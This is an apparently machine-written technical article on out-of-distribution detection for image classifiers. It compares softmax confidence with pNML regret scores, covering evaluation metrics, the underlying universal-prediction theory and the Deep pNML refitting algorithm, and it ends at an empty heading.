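# Out-of-distribution detection with learnability and regret scores compared with softmax confidence

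## Out-of-distribution detection and softmax confidence

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognizing inputs that differ in kind from a machine-learning model's training data. It is needed because an ordinary classifier cannot abstain. A network that sorts photographs into ten classes of animals and vehicles will also assign one of those classes to a photograph of a bathroom or to random noise, and its probability for that class can be close to 1. Someone who sees only the label and the probability cannot tell such an answer from a correct one.

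Most detection methods compute a score $s(x)$ for each input $x$ to a trained classifier. The score should be high for inputs like the training data (in-distribution, or ID) and low for all others (out-of-distribution, or OOD). If the score falls below a threshold, the system flags the input, perhaps for a person to review. Otherwise, it accepts the classifier's prediction. Because OOD inputs can be anything, engineers usually set the threshold using ID inputs alone, for instance so that 95% of them pass. A score is called post-hoc if it can be computed from the trained network without retraining it for detection.

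What counts as ID is partly a choice. For example, a dog-breed classifier may or may not need to accept drawings of dogs. *OpenOOD* (2022), a benchmark suite for these detectors, leaves that choice to the application and states that detection should not reduce the classifier's accuracy on ID inputs.

OOD detection differs from catching the classifier's ordinary mistakes. A blurred cat that the network labels "dog" is an ID input with a correct answer among the ten classes, while the bathroom has none. An error detector should flag the cat, but an OOD detector should let it pass. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, treated the two as related problems and used one score for both, but success at one does not reliably carry over to the other. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) found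 that methods with a record of better OOD detection did not necessarily catch more errors on ID medical images. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) compared methods on failures from a range of realistic sources and found that no prevalent method beat a softmax baseline across them.

### Measuring a detector

The usual measure of a detector is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of ID inputs the detector accepts against the share of OOD inputs it accepts as the threshold varies. The area is the probability that a random ID input gets a higher score than a random OOD input. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect detection gives 100%. Below 50%, the detector usually ranks OOD inputs as more familiar than ID inputs.

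Suppose four ID inputs have scores of 0.99, 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60, and three OOD inputs have scores of 0.97, 0.70 and 0.55. The ID input at 0.99 scores higher than all three OOD inputs, those at 0.95 and 0.80 score higher than two each, and the one at 0.60 scores higher than one. Eight of the twelve ID-OOD pairs are therefore in the right order, so the AUROC is 8/12, or about 0.67.

AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a deployed system needs a single one. *Single Layer Predictive Normalized Maximum Likelihood for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bibas, Feder and Hassner, 2021) therefore also reports the true negative rate (TNR) at a 95% true positive rate (TPR), which is the share of OOD inputs that the detector flags when the threshold lets 95% of ID inputs pass. Some papers give the complement, FPR95, which is the share of OOD inputs that pass at that threshold. In the small example, at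 least 95% of four ID inputs means all four, so the threshold is 0.60 and the detector flags one OOD input in three.

AUROC and TNR can differ greatly for the same detector. In the experiments of Bibas and colleagues, the energy score on a network trained on CIFAR-100 photographs reached an AUROC of 92.0% against Gaussian noise, but a TNR of only 9.6%. Nearly all the noise images scored lower than most real photographs, but about nine in ten noise images still scored above the threshold, which is set so that 5% of real photographs fall below it.

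Neither measure accounts for how rare OOD inputs are. If one input in a thousand is OOD, a detector with a TNR of 90% at 95% TPR raises about 55 false alarms for each OOD input it catches.

### The softmax score

A neural classifier first turns its input into an embedding $h$, the vector of features that reaches the last layer. The last layer holds one weight vector $w_k$ for each of the $K$ classes and computes the logits $z_k = w_k^\top h$, in many networks with an added constant, the bias. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities:

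$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax confidence is the largest of these, $\max_k p_k$. Papers call it MSP (maximum softmax probability), MSR (maximum softmax response) or simply "Baseline".

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed using a classifier's top softmax probability as a detection score in October 2016, although they did not trust it as the probability that a prediction is correct. The exponential in the softmax formula grows so fast that small additions to the logits can change the output a great deal, and their classifier for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, gave pure Gaussian noise an average top probability of 91%. But they noticed that genuine digits tended to score higher still. A detector only has to rank inputs, so the score can work well enough even when it is useless as a probability.

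Their image experiments used MNIST, CIFAR-10 (small color photographs in ten classes) and CIFAR-100 (the same format with 100 classes) as training sets. For OOD inputs, they used scene photographs from SUN, handwritten characters from Omniglot, printed letters from notMNIST, black-and-white CIFAR-10 photographs, and two kinds of noise.

| ID set | OOD set | AUROC (%) | Mean confidence on OOD inputs (%) |
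|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SUN scenes | 95 | 72 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 97 | 77 |
| CIFAR-100 | SUN scenes | 91 | 56 |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 88 | 77 |
| MNIST | Omniglot | 96 | 86 |
| MNIST | notMNIST | 85 | 92 |
| MNIST | CIFAR-10, black and white | 95 | 87 |
| MNIST | Gaussian noise | 90 | 91 |
| MNIST | Uniform noise | 99 | 83 |

Every AUROC for OOD detection is far above chance, although the average confidence on OOD inputs is always at least 56%. The same confidence score separates correct from incorrect answers on ID test images with AUROCs of 97% (MNIST), 93% (CIFAR-10) and 87% (CIFAR-100).

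Hendrycks and Gimpel also showed that another method could outperform their softmax baseline. They attached a decoder to the digit classifier and trained a small extra module to tell clean images from artificially distorted ones. Average AUROC over five OOD sets rose from 93% to 100%, so the network's internal features contained information missing from its output probabilities. They asked later researchers to report softmax results from their own classifiers alongside any new method, and much of the field has since done so.

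### Why confidence can be high far from the data

If a classifier with three classes produces the logits (4, 1, 0), softmax gives the top class a probability of 54.6/(54.6 + 2.7 + 1) = 0.936. If the last layer has no bias, doubling the embedding's length without changing its direction doubles the logits to (8, 2, 0) and raises the top probability to 0.997. The softmax formula doesn't include the training data, so the confidence is the same whether thousands of training embeddings lie near the new point or none do.

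The opposite problem is that softmax ignores some changes altogether. Add 10 to every logit and (14, 11, 10) gives 0.936 again. Subtract 10 instead and (−6, −9, −10) also gives 0.936, even though every class now has a strongly negative logit. Dividing numerator and denominator by the largest exponential shows why:

$$\log \max_k p_k = -\log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{\,z_j - z_{\max}}$$

Softmax confidence depends only on the gaps between the logits, so an input that matches one class well and the rest moderately can get the same score as an input that matches no class but fits one slightly less badly than the others. Ray and Srivastava (2026) recount in *VOLTA* that the log of this confidence is the energy score computed after subtracting the largest logit from every logit, which discards their absolute level.

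The doubling example extends to whole networks. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* for networks built from linear layers and the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. As $\alpha$ grows, the scaled input $\alpha x$ eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there on, logit $k$ equals $\alpha\, v_k^\top x + a_k$, with $v_k$ and $a_k$ fixed. The gap between the logit with the steepest slope and each of the others then grows in proportion to $\alpha$, so the probability of that class tends to 1. The proof needs only that no two classes share the same $v_k$ in any region, and it covers almost every direction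 $x$.

Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have an upper limit, but they tried the construction anyway. For their ordinary CIFAR-10 network, noise images had to be scaled by a median factor of 8.1 to reach 99.9% confidence. After the scaled images were projected back into the valid pixel range, 99.9% of them still received confidence above 95%.

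Given all this, the 2016 results look surprisingly good. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) tried to explain them in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* by writing each logit as $\lVert w_k\rVert\,\lVert h\rVert\cos\theta_k$, where $\theta_k$ is the angle between the embedding and the weight vector of class $k$. The length of the embedding therefore multiplies every logit, like an inverse temperature. Doubling it inflated the confidence in the example above, while halving it changes the logits from (4, 1, 0) to (2, 0.5, 0) and lowers the confidence from 0.936 to 0.736. In trained image networks, OOD inputs tend to have shorter embeddings. The later layers respond to features that distinguish the training classes, and an unrelated image has few of them, so its embedding is shorter or points in an unusual direction. When the researchers gave a digit classifier about 100 million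 random black-and-white patterns, the patterns with the highest confidence all had features that resembled those of digits.

The length effect therefore often helps, but it isn't guaranteed to. Pearce and colleagues also measured the errors that remain. They trained a ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, on each of five image sets in turn and used the other four as OOD data. Softmax entropy, a close relative of softmax confidence, averaged an AUROC of 88.4%, which is 11.6 points short of perfect. They attributed 4.2 of those points to OOD embeddings that land where softmax is more confident than on the training data, a problem that overlapping training classes make worse. They attributed the other 7.4 to feature overlap, where an ID input and an OOD input have practically the same embedding. The figure for overlap is too high if their density model of the training embeddings was poor.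 Even so, no post-hoc score that uses only the last embedding can separate two inputs whose embeddings are the same.

Softmax confidence sometimes detects OOD inputs worse than chance. Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, fine-tuned a ResNet-18 to sort apple leaves into five classes, four diseases and "healthy", with a balanced accuracy of 93%. Softmax confidence then had an AUROC of only 0.482 on photographs of cars and 0.415 on flowers. The energy score, which retains the absolute level of the logits, performed about the same on this network, with AUROCs of 0.516 and 0.404. Retraining with five independent yes-or-no outputs in place of softmax, still without any OOD data, raised the AUROCs to 0.751 and 0.794. In this case, much of the problem therefore came from how softmax training had shaped the network, and changing the score computed from the same logits did not fix it.

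### Near-OOD and far-OOD

The difficulty of OOD detection depends heavily on the choice of OOD inputs. *OpenOOD* sorts them by the kind of shift into near-OOD sets, which differ from the ID set only in the classes they show, and far-OOD sets, which also look obviously different. When CIFAR-10 is the ID set, the standard near-OOD set is CIFAR-100, which has the same kind of small color photographs but of different classes. Recent work such as *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses digits, house numbers, textures and scenes as far-OOD sets. *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) counts Gaussian noise as far-OOD too.

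Papers draw the boundary between near-OOD and far-OOD differently. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) measures distance with the image model CLIP and moves house numbers into a middle group. ImageNet's classes are too diverse for a clean semantic split, so *Exploiting Local Flatness* labels OOD datasets "near" or "far" by how hard they are to detect, which makes near-OOD harder by definition.

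Some classes in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 overlap. According to *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), the CIFAR-10 class "automobile" contains many vans, which also appear under "bus" in CIFAR-100, and "truck" in CIFAR-10 looks much like "pickup truck" in CIFAR-100. A detector that accepts a pickup truck as a truck is marked wrong for a defensible decision, so 100% is not a sensible target here.

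Near-OOD images are usually harder to detect than far-OOD images, but the gap can be small. In *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (2026) trained ordinary classifiers five times and scored them by softmax entropy. With CIFAR-10 as the ID set, AUROC averaged 88.2% on near-OOD images and 91.0% on far-OOD images. With CIFAR-100, the averages were 80.9% and 80.5%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

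Softmax confidence gives its most erratic results on noise, even though no person would mistake noise for a photograph. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network of Hein and colleagues was more confident on smoothed noise (82.5% on average) than on CIFAR-100 photographs (76.4%), and it detected the noise slightly less well, with an AUROC of 82.7% against 85.6%. Bibas and colleagues tested a DenseNet, another convolutional design, and found AUROCs of 96.6% on uniform noise and 97.6% on Gaussian noise after training on CIFAR-10. The same design trained on CIFAR-100 gave 43.3% and 30.6%, which means it was typically more confident about noise than about real test photographs. The CIFAR-100 network of Hendrycks and Gimpel had reached 88% on Gaussian noise.

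"Far" therefore describes the images and does not predict what score a given method will assign them. A large gain over softmax confidence on noise can come from an unusually bad baseline, so it is weak evidence about performance on CIFAR-100 photographs or other near-OOD inputs.

### A different question

Softmax confidence measures how confident the model is, which can be low for more than one reason. For example, a handwritten figure halfway between a 1 and a 7 is an ID input that should get low confidence. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that uncertainty-based detectors in general conflate being uncertain with being OOD. They argue that detectors based on distance between embeddings have a similar flaw, since an input can have an unusual embedding without being OOD.

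Regret scores measure how many different labels a model could fit to an input while still fitting its training data, whereas softmax confidence measures how confident the model already is. The method adds the input to the training set with one possible label, refits the model, and records the probability that the refitted model gives to that label. It then repeats this for every other label. If the training data determine the label, only one label gets a high probability, because the existing examples keep the model from fitting the others. If they don't, one added example may be enough to make the model fit any of several labels, however confident it was before refitting.

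## Regret and the pNML learner

The refitting procedure comes from universal prediction, a branch of information theory about how well one can predict without knowing the process that generates the data. The theory compares the learner with a better-informed competitor, and the regret score is the gap in performance between them.

### The individual setting

Most learning theory assumes that data come from a probability distribution. In the PAC (probably approximately correct) framework, training and test examples are drawn independently from the same unknown distribution. An algorithm is good if, for most training sets, it does nearly as well as the best model in a given class. An OOD input comes from a different distribution by definition, so a PAC guarantee for the classifier does not cover it.

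The survey *Universal Prediction* (Merhav and Feder, 1998) describes the data in the individual setting as one fixed sequence, with no assumption that a random process produced it. This makes it unclear what counts as predicting well, because some predictor with the answers built in gets every symbol of any given sequence right, while any deterministic predictor gets every symbol of some sequence wrong. Randomized guesses ease the second problem, but ruling out the predictor with built-in answers requires limiting the comparison to a chosen class of predictors. A predictor's regret is then how much worse it does than the member of that class that turns out best in retrospect.

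Fogel and Feder (2018), in *Universal Supervised Learning for Individual Data*, applied this idea to a learner that sees a training set and must then label one test input. All the examples are fixed and arbitrary, and an adversary who knows the learner's method may even choose the test label. Vituri and Feder (2026), in *Misspecified Universal Learning*, place this setting at one extreme of a range of assumptions about the data. At the other extreme, the data come from a model in the learner's own class. Intermediate cases allow a wider set of distributions, and Fogel and Feder's setting allows every distribution.

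This generality makes regret attractive for OOD detection, where the source of test inputs is unknown. Bibas and colleagues justified their 2021 detector on the ground that the theory does not require knowing that source.

### The genie

Let $\mathcal{D}_N = \{(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_N,y_N)\}$ be the training set, $x$ the test input and $y$ its unknown label, one of $C$ classes. The learner gives each label a probability $q(y|x)$, and its log-loss is $-\log q(y|x)$ for the true label. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.36 nats if the true label was given a probability of 0.7, 4.6 nats if it was given 0.01, and infinite if it was given zero. As Merhav and Feder explain, log-loss is also the ideal length of a compressed code for the outcome, so results about data compression also apply to prediction.

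The model class is a set of conditional distributions $p_\theta(y|x)$, one for each parameter setting $\theta$. For a neural network of a given design, $\theta$ could be all of its weights. The trained model (ERM) is the member of the class with the lowest total log-loss on $\mathcal{D}_N$.

The competitor is a "genie" that knows the true test label. It has to use a model from the same class, and it does not know which of the $N+1$ examples is the test. It therefore picks the model that fits all of them best:

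$$\hat\theta(\mathcal{D}_N;x,y)=\arg\min_{\theta}\Big[-\log p_\theta(y|x)-\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(y_n|x_n)\Big]$$

If the genie knew which example was the test, it could ignore the training set and choose a model that gives the test label a probability near 1. In a flexible class it could do this for any label, so even the best learner could have a regret of $\log C$ no matter how much training data there was, and the comparison would be useless. Fogel and Feder acknowledge that their version may seem unfair to the genie, since the learner knows which example is the test and the genie does not. They also note that several models may tie for the best fit while giving the test label different probabilities. Choosing among them then requires a rule, such as a specific training procedure.

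The regret of a learner $q$ is its log-loss minus the genie's:

$$R(q;x,y)=\log\frac{p_{\hat\theta(\mathcal{D}_N;x,y)}(y|x)}{q(y|x)}$$

### The best learner in the worst case

The learner does not know $y$, so Fogel and Feder look for the $q$ whose largest regret over all labels is as small as possible:

$$\Gamma(x)=\min_q\max_y R(q;x,y)$$

Write $g_y$ for the probability that the genie gives to label $y$ when $y$ is the true label. These are the probabilities that the refitting procedure records. Each $g_y$ comes from a different model, so together they need not sum to 1. The solution divides each by their sum:

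$$q_{\text{pNML}}(y|x)=\frac{g_y}{\sum_{y'}g_{y'}},\qquad \Gamma(x)=\log\sum_{y'}g_{y'}$$

This learner, called predictive normalized maximum likelihood (pNML), has the lowest possible worst-case regret. Substituting $q_{\text{pNML}}$ into the regret cancels $g_y$ and leaves $\Gamma = \log\sum_{y'} g_{y'}$, which is the same for every label. Any other learner's probabilities also sum to 1, so it must assign at least one label a lower probability than pNML does. If that label is the true one, the learner's regret exceeds $\Gamma$, so its worst-case regret is higher than pNML's. Information theorists call this an equalizer argument.

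The pNML learner's log-loss is therefore always the genie's log-loss plus $\Gamma$. *Deep pNML* (Bibas, Fogel and Feder, 2019) compares $\Gamma$ to insurance, because the learner accepts this extra loss on every label to avoid a very large loss on one of them.

For an exact fit, $\Gamma$ lies between 0 and $\log C$. The upper limit holds because no $g_y$ can exceed 1. The limit is 2.30 nats for ten classes and 4.61 for a hundred.

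The lower limit comes from comparing the refitted model with the trained one, which gives label $y$ the probability $p_0(y)$. The trained model has the lowest possible loss on the $N$ training examples, so the refitted model's loss on them is at least as high. But the refitted model has the lowest possible loss on all $N+1$ examples, so its loss on the added example can be no higher than the trained model's. Therefore $g_y\ge p_0(y)$ for every label. The values $p_0(y)$ sum to 1, so the values $g_y$ sum to at least 1.

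Fogel and Feder reach the same limit by assuming that refitting with label $y$ gives $y$ at least as much probability as refitting with any other label does. This assumption can fail with three or more labels. Suppose the model class has two models. Model A gives three labels the probabilities (0.45, 0.10, 0.45). Model B gives them (0.46, 0.46, 0.08), and its training loss is 1 nat higher. Refitting with label 1 selects A, and refitting with label 2 selects B, but B gives label 1 a probability of 0.46, compared with 0.45 under A, so the assumption fails. The comparison with the trained model avoids this problem but still needs an exact fit. If a refit stops after a few training steps, the computed value can in principle fall below zero.

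### An example without inputs

The simplest case has no inputs, only a sequence of zeros and ones such as coin flips. Each model in the class assigns a fixed probability to a one. After $k$ ones among $N$ labels, the trained model's estimate is $k/N$. Ollivier (2015), in *Laplace's rule of succession in information geometry*, points out that this estimate is unsafe for prediction because, if every flip so far has come up tails, the estimate for heads is zero and a single head would give infinite log-loss.

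If the next label is a one, the genie fits $k+1$ ones among $N+1$ labels, so $g_1=(k+1)/(N+1)$. If it is a zero, $g_0=(N-k+1)/(N+1)$. The two sum to $(N+2)/(N+1)$, so

$$q_{\text{pNML}}(1)=\frac{k+1}{N+2},\qquad \Gamma=\log\frac{N+2}{N+1}$$

The probability is Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one to the count of each outcome before dividing. With two ones among three labels, the numbers are:

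| Next label | Genie | Trained model | pNML | Regret of trained model | Regret of pNML |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.667 | 0.600 | 0.118 | 0.223 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.400 | 0.405 | 0.223 |

The trained model has lower regret than pNML if the next outcome is a one and higher regret if it is a zero. Its worst-case regret is 0.405 nats, compared with 0.223 for pNML.

In this example $\Gamma$ depends on the number of observed labels but not on how evenly they split. With no data it is $\log 2$, or 0.693, the maximum for two classes. After 1,000 flips it is 0.001, even if exactly half were ones and the best prediction is 50:50. In that case the next flip is as uncertain as possible and softmax confidence would be at its minimum, but learning the result would barely change the model. Regret can therefore distinguish an ambiguous ID input, like the figure halfway between a 1 and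 a 7, from one for which the training data provide little information.

### From data compression to pNML

The formula predates its use in supervised learning. In 1987 the information theorist Yurii Shtarkov looked for a way to assign probabilities to whole sequences so that the resulting code would never be much longer than the best code in hindsight. His solution, normalized maximum likelihood (NML), takes the probability of each sequence under its own best-fitting model and divides it by the sum of these probabilities over all sequences of the same length. For two coin flips, the best-fitting models give 00 and 11 a probability of 1 each, and 01 and 10 a probability of 1/4 each. The sum is 2.5, so the NML probabilities are 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. By the same equalizer argument, the regret is $\log 2.5$, or 0.92 nats, for every sequence.

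Roos and Rissanen, in *On Sequentially Normalized Maximum Likelihood Models*, name two drawbacks of normalized maximum likelihood (NML). First, its normalizing sum is often hard to compute, since there are $2^n$ binary sequences of length $n$. Second, NML distributions for different lengths can contradict each other. For example, the probability that a sequence of coin flips starts with 00 is 0.400 under the distribution for two flips but 0.397 under the one for three.

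Normalizing over the next symbol alone removes both problems. Roos, Silander and colleagues described such a method, called sNML-1, in *Bayesian Network Structure Learning using Factorized NML Universal Models* (2008). It is the pNML formula without inputs, and they noted that it gives Laplace's rule for binary data. A related method normalizes the probability of the whole sequence so far instead of the probability of the new symbol, and its predictions are more extreme. After a single 1, it gives another 1 a probability of 4/5, while Laplace's rule gives 2/3.

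Fogel and Feder credit this earlier work, which used the formula mainly as an easier-to-compute substitute for NML. They added the test input and justified the formula by comparing the learner with a genie that does not know which example is the test. Several different methods in this family have similar names. For instance, *Confidence Sequences for Generalized Linear Models via Regret Analysis* (2025) lists a "contextual NML" from 2024, which predicts sequences of labels with inputs and has its own optimality property.

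### Regret as a measure of learnability

Once the training set and the model class are fixed, $\Gamma$ depends only on the test input. Consider two inputs to a two-class model:

| | Genie's probabilities | Sum | Regret | pNML probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | 0.99, 0.02 | 1.01 | 0.01 | 0.98, 0.02 |
| Input B | 0.95, 0.90 | 1.85 | 0.62 | 0.51, 0.49 |

For input A, the training data almost determine the label. Even when A is added to the training set with the second label, the refitted model assigns that label a probability of only 0.02. For input B, adding a single example of B with either label is enough to make the refitted model confident in that label.

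The trained model may still have been confident about B. Refitting cannot lower the probability of the added label, so the trained model gave the first label at most 0.95 and the second at most 0.90. Its probability for the first label was therefore between 0.10 and 0.95. Softmax confidence could have been as high as 0.95, even though B's regret is close to the maximum of 0.69. For input A, the same reasoning gives a range of only 0.98 to 0.99.

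Fogel and Feder call $\Gamma$ a pointwise learnability measure because it gives a number to a single test input, given a particular training set. Older measures such as the VC dimension give one number to a whole model class, according to how many labelings of a set of points it can fit.

They illustrated it with inputs drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and models that assign one probability to label 1 below a threshold and another above it. Averaged over many training sets, regret was highest near the true threshold, where a single new label can move the fitted threshold. This high-regret region narrowed as the training set grew. Elsewhere, regret fell roughly in proportion to $1/N$ and was higher on the side of the threshold with fewer training examples.

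The measure resembles stability, another idea from learning theory. A learning algorithm is stable if changing one training example has little effect on what it learns, and theorists use this to bound its error on new data. Regret leaves the training examples alone and adds a new one. Fogel, Shapira and Feder (2020), in *Efficient Data-Dependent Learnability*, describe it as measuring, in some sense, how much one more example could change the prediction. Because the trained model's probabilities sum to 1, that description can be made exact:

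$$e^{\Gamma}-1=\sum_y\big[g_y-p_0(y)\big]$$

The right-hand side sums the probability each label gains when that label is added. The total is 0.01 for input A and 0.85 for input B.

How much a label gains depends on the weight of the new example. Fogel and Feder describe a family of learners that multiply the training set's log-likelihood by a factor $\lambda$. Setting $\lambda=1$ gives pNML. As $\lambda$ grows, the learner approaches the trained model and the regret approaches zero, while at $\lambda=0$ the training set has no influence. In the example with three coin flips, $\lambda=10$ lowers the regret from 0.223 to $\log(32/31)$, or 0.032. A regret value is therefore useful mainly when compared with values from the same procedure for other inputs.

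This use of "learnability" differs from the PAC sense, which concerns whether an algorithm that sees only ID data can learn to detect OOD inputs. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) proved several impossibility theorems for such learning and gave conditions under which it is possible. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) showed that it can be impossible even when ID and OOD inputs never overlap.

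### What the theorem leaves open

The pNML theorem compares different learners on the same input, but a detector has to compare different inputs. The proof does not imply that OOD inputs have higher regret than ID inputs.

The theorem also assumes that the true label is one of the $C$ classes. The bathroom photograph belongs to none of them, so it has no log-loss for the theorem to bound. One can still compute $\Gamma$ for the photograph, but experiments are needed to tell whether the result is useful for detection.

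Low regret does not guarantee a good prediction, even when a correct label exists. If the true label of input A is the second one, the genie's loss is 3.91 nats and pNML's is 3.92. The regret is tiny because the genie also has to fit the training data, so it does almost as badly as pNML. Fogel and Feder conjectured in 2018 that the trained model generalizes well where regret is low, but left the proof for later work.

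An input can also be far from all the training data and still have low regret. In the threshold example, every training input lies between 0 and 1, but the models use only the order of the inputs. If the threshold can be any number, an input of 50 has the same regret as one just above the largest training input. Bibas and colleagues found something similar in 2021 when they fitted a single-layer network to two classes of iris flowers. Regret was high in two corners of the plot that had no training data. It was low in the other two empty corners, which were far from the decision boundary, because one more example there would hardly have changed the prediction.

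The opposite failure is high regret on ordinary inputs. *Leave-One-Out Learning with Log-Loss* (Fogel and Feder, 2025) gives an example in which each model assigns label 1 to a single value of $x$ and label 0 to everything else. Suppose the training set contains $N$ different inputs, all with label 0. If a new input has label 1, the model whose special value is that input fits all the data perfectly. If it has label 0, a model whose special value is neither the new input nor a training input does so too. Both genie probabilities are 1, so the regret is $\log 2$, the maximum, for every new input, however large $N$ is. The regret therefore cannot separate ordinary new inputs from out-of-distribution ones in this example.

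That class of models is easier to learn under another criterion the paper proposes, which leaves out each example in turn and averages the regret over all of them. The best achievable worst-case regret then shrinks roughly like $\log N/N$. The two researchers, who had introduced pNML seven years earlier, conclude that learning from a fixed batch of individual data still has no "satisfactory and accepted" criterion.

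Large neural networks have a similar problem because they can fit a training set perfectly even when its labels are random, as Bibas and colleagues recall in *Deep pNML*. If a network can fit its training set plus one more input with any label, an exact refit pushes every $g_y$ toward 1. The regret then approaches $\log C$ for almost any new image, whether ID or OOD. A usable score needs a more limited refit, such as one that changes only some layers or runs for a few training steps from the trained weights. The choice of limit helps determine which inputs get high regret.

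## Refitting the network for every possible label (Deep pNML, 2019)

In *Deep pNML*, Bibas and colleagues limited the refit by freezing most of the network and training the rest for only a few passes over the data.

### The algorithm

1. Train the network in the usual way by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights on one small batch of examples at a time. This gives the trained model.
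2. Take one test image, pair it with one possible label, and add the pair to the training set.
3. Starting from the trained weights, continue SGD on the enlarged set for a fixed number of epochs (passes through the data).
4. Record the probability that the fine-tuned network gives to the added label for the test image.
5. Return to the trained weights and repeat steps 2 to 4 for every other label.
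6. Add up the recorded probabilities. The logarithm of the sum is the regret, and each probability divided by the sum is the pNML prediction.

Suppose that for one image the ten recorded probabilities are 0.99 for "cat", 0.30 for "dog" and 0.01 for each of the other eight classes. They sum to 1.37. The paper defines the regret as the base-10 logarithm of this sum, which is 0.14 here. If another image reaches 0.90 under four labels and 0.20 under the other six, the sum is 4.8 and the regret is 0.68. With ten classes, the maximum regret is 1. Multiplying a regret by 2.30 converts it to nats.

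The main experiment used a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, with a learning rate that fell from 0.1 to 0.001. Fine-tuning took 10 epochs per label at a learning rate of 0.001 and updated only the last residual block and the final layer, a total of 37,504 weights. That total equals one 3×3 convolution with 64 channels in and out (36,864 weights) plus a final layer from 64 features to ten classes (640), which fits the paper's later description of fine-tuning "the last two layers".

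### The cost of one score

Scoring a single image takes 100 epochs, ten for each of the ten labels, which is half as many as the original training took. A fine-tuning epoch takes somewhat less computation than an original training epoch because the frozen layers need no gradients, but it still passes all 50,000 training images through the network. The training set also has to stay available for as long as the detector is in use. The number of epochs grows with the number of classes, so the same method would take 1,000 epochs per image on CIFAR-100.

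Zhou and Levine (2020), in *Amortized Conditional Normalized Maximum Likelihood*, timed this kind of refitting, which they call conditional normalized maximum likelihood (CNML), on a single graphics card. Each epoch added 102 seconds to the time needed to score one image with VGG16, a mid-sized convolutional network, and 359 seconds with a large wide ResNet. Ordinary prediction took 0.0013 and 0.004 seconds, respectively. At ten epochs, scoring one image would take at least 17 minutes with VGG16 and an hour with the ResNet. They ran the full procedure only on MNIST digits because it was too slow for their other datasets.

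### The out-of-distribution test

Bibas and colleagues computed the regret for 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, 100 photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset, and 100 images of Gaussian noise. The refitting took about 5,100 times as many epochs as the original training. They compared regret with softmax confidence and with $1-p_2/p_1$, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the largest and second-largest class probabilities.

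Instead of AUROC, they measured how far apart the histograms of ID and OOD scores were. Call the two histograms $q_1$ and $q_2$. The first measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over both directions:

$$D_{KL}=\tfrac12\Big[\sum q_1\log\frac{q_1}{q_2}+\sum q_2\log\frac{q_2}{q_1}\Big]$$

The second is the Bhattacharyya distance, $D_B=-\log\sum\sqrt{q_1q_2}$. The third, $D_{LRT}$, comes from the theory of likelihood-ratio tests. It is the KL divergence of a blend of the two histograms from either one, with the blend chosen to make the two divergences equal. All three are zero for identical histograms and grow as the histograms separate.

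| OOD set | Score | $D_{KL}$ | $D_B$ | $D_{LRT}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Softmax confidence | 0.794 | 0.188 | 0.113 |
| Noise | $1-p_2/p_1$ | 0.643 | 0.162 | 0.164 |
| Noise | Regret | 3.583 | 0.652 | 0.658 |
| SVHN | Softmax confidence | 0.777 | 0.189 | 0.108 |
| SVHN | $1-p_2/p_1$ | 0.701 | 0.152 | 0.153 |
| SVHN | Regret | 2.950 | 0.517 | 0.535 |

Regret performs much better than the other two scores on every measure and on both OOD sets. The paper's histograms also separate clearly for regret but overlap almost entirely for the other two.

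Some of the softmax numbers look wrong. $D_{LRT}$ cannot be smaller than $D_B$ if both come from the same histograms and use the same logarithm, yet it is smaller in both softmax rows. In the other four rows the two are nearly equal, as expected. The revised version of the paper describes only $D_{KL}$ and $D_{LRT}$. Regret leads by too much for this discrepancy to reverse the ranking, but it is another reason not to rely much on the exact ratios.

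These numbers give only a rough idea of how well regret detects OOD images. If the Bhattacharyya distances use natural logarithms, the best rule for separating equal numbers of noise and CIFAR-10 images by regret would misclassify between 7% and 26% of them. With base-10 logarithms, the range is 1% to 11%. Divergence also doesn't depend on which images score higher, so if half the OOD images scored below every ID image and the other half scored above, all three measures would be very large but AUROC would be 50%.

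The OOD samples are also small. With 100 images, many histogram bins hold one image or none, and the KL divergence is infinite if a bin is empty in one histogram but not in the other. The reported value therefore depends on the bin width and on how the calculation treats empty bins. Even a simple detection rate would be imprecise. If a detector flagged 90 of the 100 SVHN images, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 83% to 94%.

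Both OOD sets are also far-OOD, and the paper cites ODIN, a stronger 2017 detector, but doesn't compare against it. The experiment is decent evidence that regret can beat softmax confidence on images obviously unlike the training data, but it doesn't test near-OOD detection.

### Does regret track reliability?

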